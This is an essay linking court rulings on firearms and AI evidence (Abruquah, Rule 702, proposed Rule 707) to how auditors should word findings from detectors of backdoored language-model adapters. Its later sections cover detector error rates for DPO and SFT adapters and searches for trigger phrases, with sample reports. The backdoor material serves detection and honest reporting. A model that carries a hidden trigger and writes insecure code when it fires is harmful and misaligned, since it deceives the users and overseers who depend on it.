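Someone shot Abruquah's roommate five times in 2012, and police found a Taurus revolver that Abruquah had told them was his. The trial judge barred the firearms examiner from claiming practical or scientific certainty but let him report an identification. The examiner told the jury, without qualification, that the revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene.

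The supreme court held that this went too far. On the evidence before the trial judge, the examiner's method could reliably support a conclusion that marks were consistent or inconsistent with those from a particular gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun fired the bullets. Fader describes the problem as an "analytical gap" between what a method can support and what the expert says. The court could not be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the testimony had not influenced the verdict, so it ordered a new trial.

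The trial judge had barred the words about certainty but allowed the strong claim. An auditor can make the same mistake by deleting "99% certain" from a report that still says "this model contains a backdoor".

The court declined to consider newer studies that the state cited on appeal, including the blind tests from Houston and the study with plastic casts, because the trial judge had not seen them. The ruling therefore does not settle the science, and the court left open the possibility that such studies could change the result in another case.

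Maryland's appeals courts have since applied the ruling both to exclude and to admit examiners' testimony. In June 2025 one found an examiner's testimony inadmissible and reversed a murder conviction, according to Mealey's *Md. Appeals Court Finds Toolmark Testimony Inadmissible, Reverses Murder Conviction* (2025). Two months later, Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reported a decision that accepted an examiner's more cautious testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of the evidence from two crime scenes.

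Such wording is safe but gives a jury very little information, because it would be equally true whether one gun or a million could have left the marks. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners made an identification for roughly 90% of same-source pairs and 0.6% of different-source pairs. That gives a likelihood ratio of around 160 for guns and examiners like those in the study. This evidence is stronger than "consistent with" suggests, but not strong enough to justify "fired from this gun". Reporting the two rates would be more accurate, as long as the examiner adds that the ratio could be much lower for guns from the same batch.

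Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony in federal courts must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and reliably apply reliable methods to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had left doubts about these requirements for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment therefore made the rule state explicitly that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. This standard applies to the reliability of the testimony and does not mean that a detector's flag must be right more than half the time.

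### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a witness with no expertise reports the system's output. Someone who downloaded a detector and ran it on a competitor's model might be able to read the score to a jury without having to defend the method.

To close this gap, the committee that advises on the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine output offered without an expert. Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed yet, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but it did not recommend adopting the draft or publishing it again.

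The accompanying note would suit auditing classifiers quite well. Furman reports that, under the note, judges would ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent groups have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the party offering the evidence could still rely on validation studies that show a low error rate. This exception would be risky if judges read it loosely, because a detector that recognises only DPO can have an error rate of zero in a validation study. "Similar circumstances" would therefore have to include how the developer made the model.

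The proposal has made little visible progress since. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the advisory committee, listed it only as still under consideration. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

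Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The advisory committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay rule and its exceptions are already a good way to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones.

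### Wording the conclusion

Suppose an auditor examines an adapter, M, whose documentation says that its developer used DPO. The detector flags M, but a search for a trigger finds nothing. An overstated report might read:

> Adapter M contains a hidden backdoor. Our detector is 99% accurate, so there is only a 1% chance that M is safe.

This report treats the false positive rate as the chance that M is harmless. It also leaves out the failed search and does not say which models the 99% came from. A justified report on the same results would be longer:

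> Our detector flagged adapter M (file hash in the appendix). In our tests it flagged 95% of DPO adapters with a backdoor, 60% of DPO adapters without one and 1% of harmless SFT adapters. M is a DPO adapter according to its documentation, so the flag is only weak evidence of a backdoor. We searched for trigger phrases of up to five words and found none. The same search found the trigger in 80% of our backdoored test adapters and reported a trigger in 2% of the harmless ones. M also wrote no insecure code in response to 300 ordinary programming requests. We have not shown that M has a backdoor, but we cannot rule out a longer trigger, a trigger based on a topic, or harmful behaviour other than insecure code.

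This conclusion depends heavily on comparing M with other DPO adapters. If the two methods' errors are independent, the flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 1.6 and the failed search multiplies them by 0.2, so together they reduce the odds to about a third of their earlier value. An auditor who compared M with SFT adapters would multiply the odds by 95 instead of 1.6, and would conclude that the same two results had raised the odds about 19-fold.

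The file hash identifies the exact model that the auditor tested. An auditor who can reach a model only through a company's online service has no file to hash, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the company may update the model without telling anyone. The auditor should then report the test dates and limit any conclusions to the model that the service was running on those dates.
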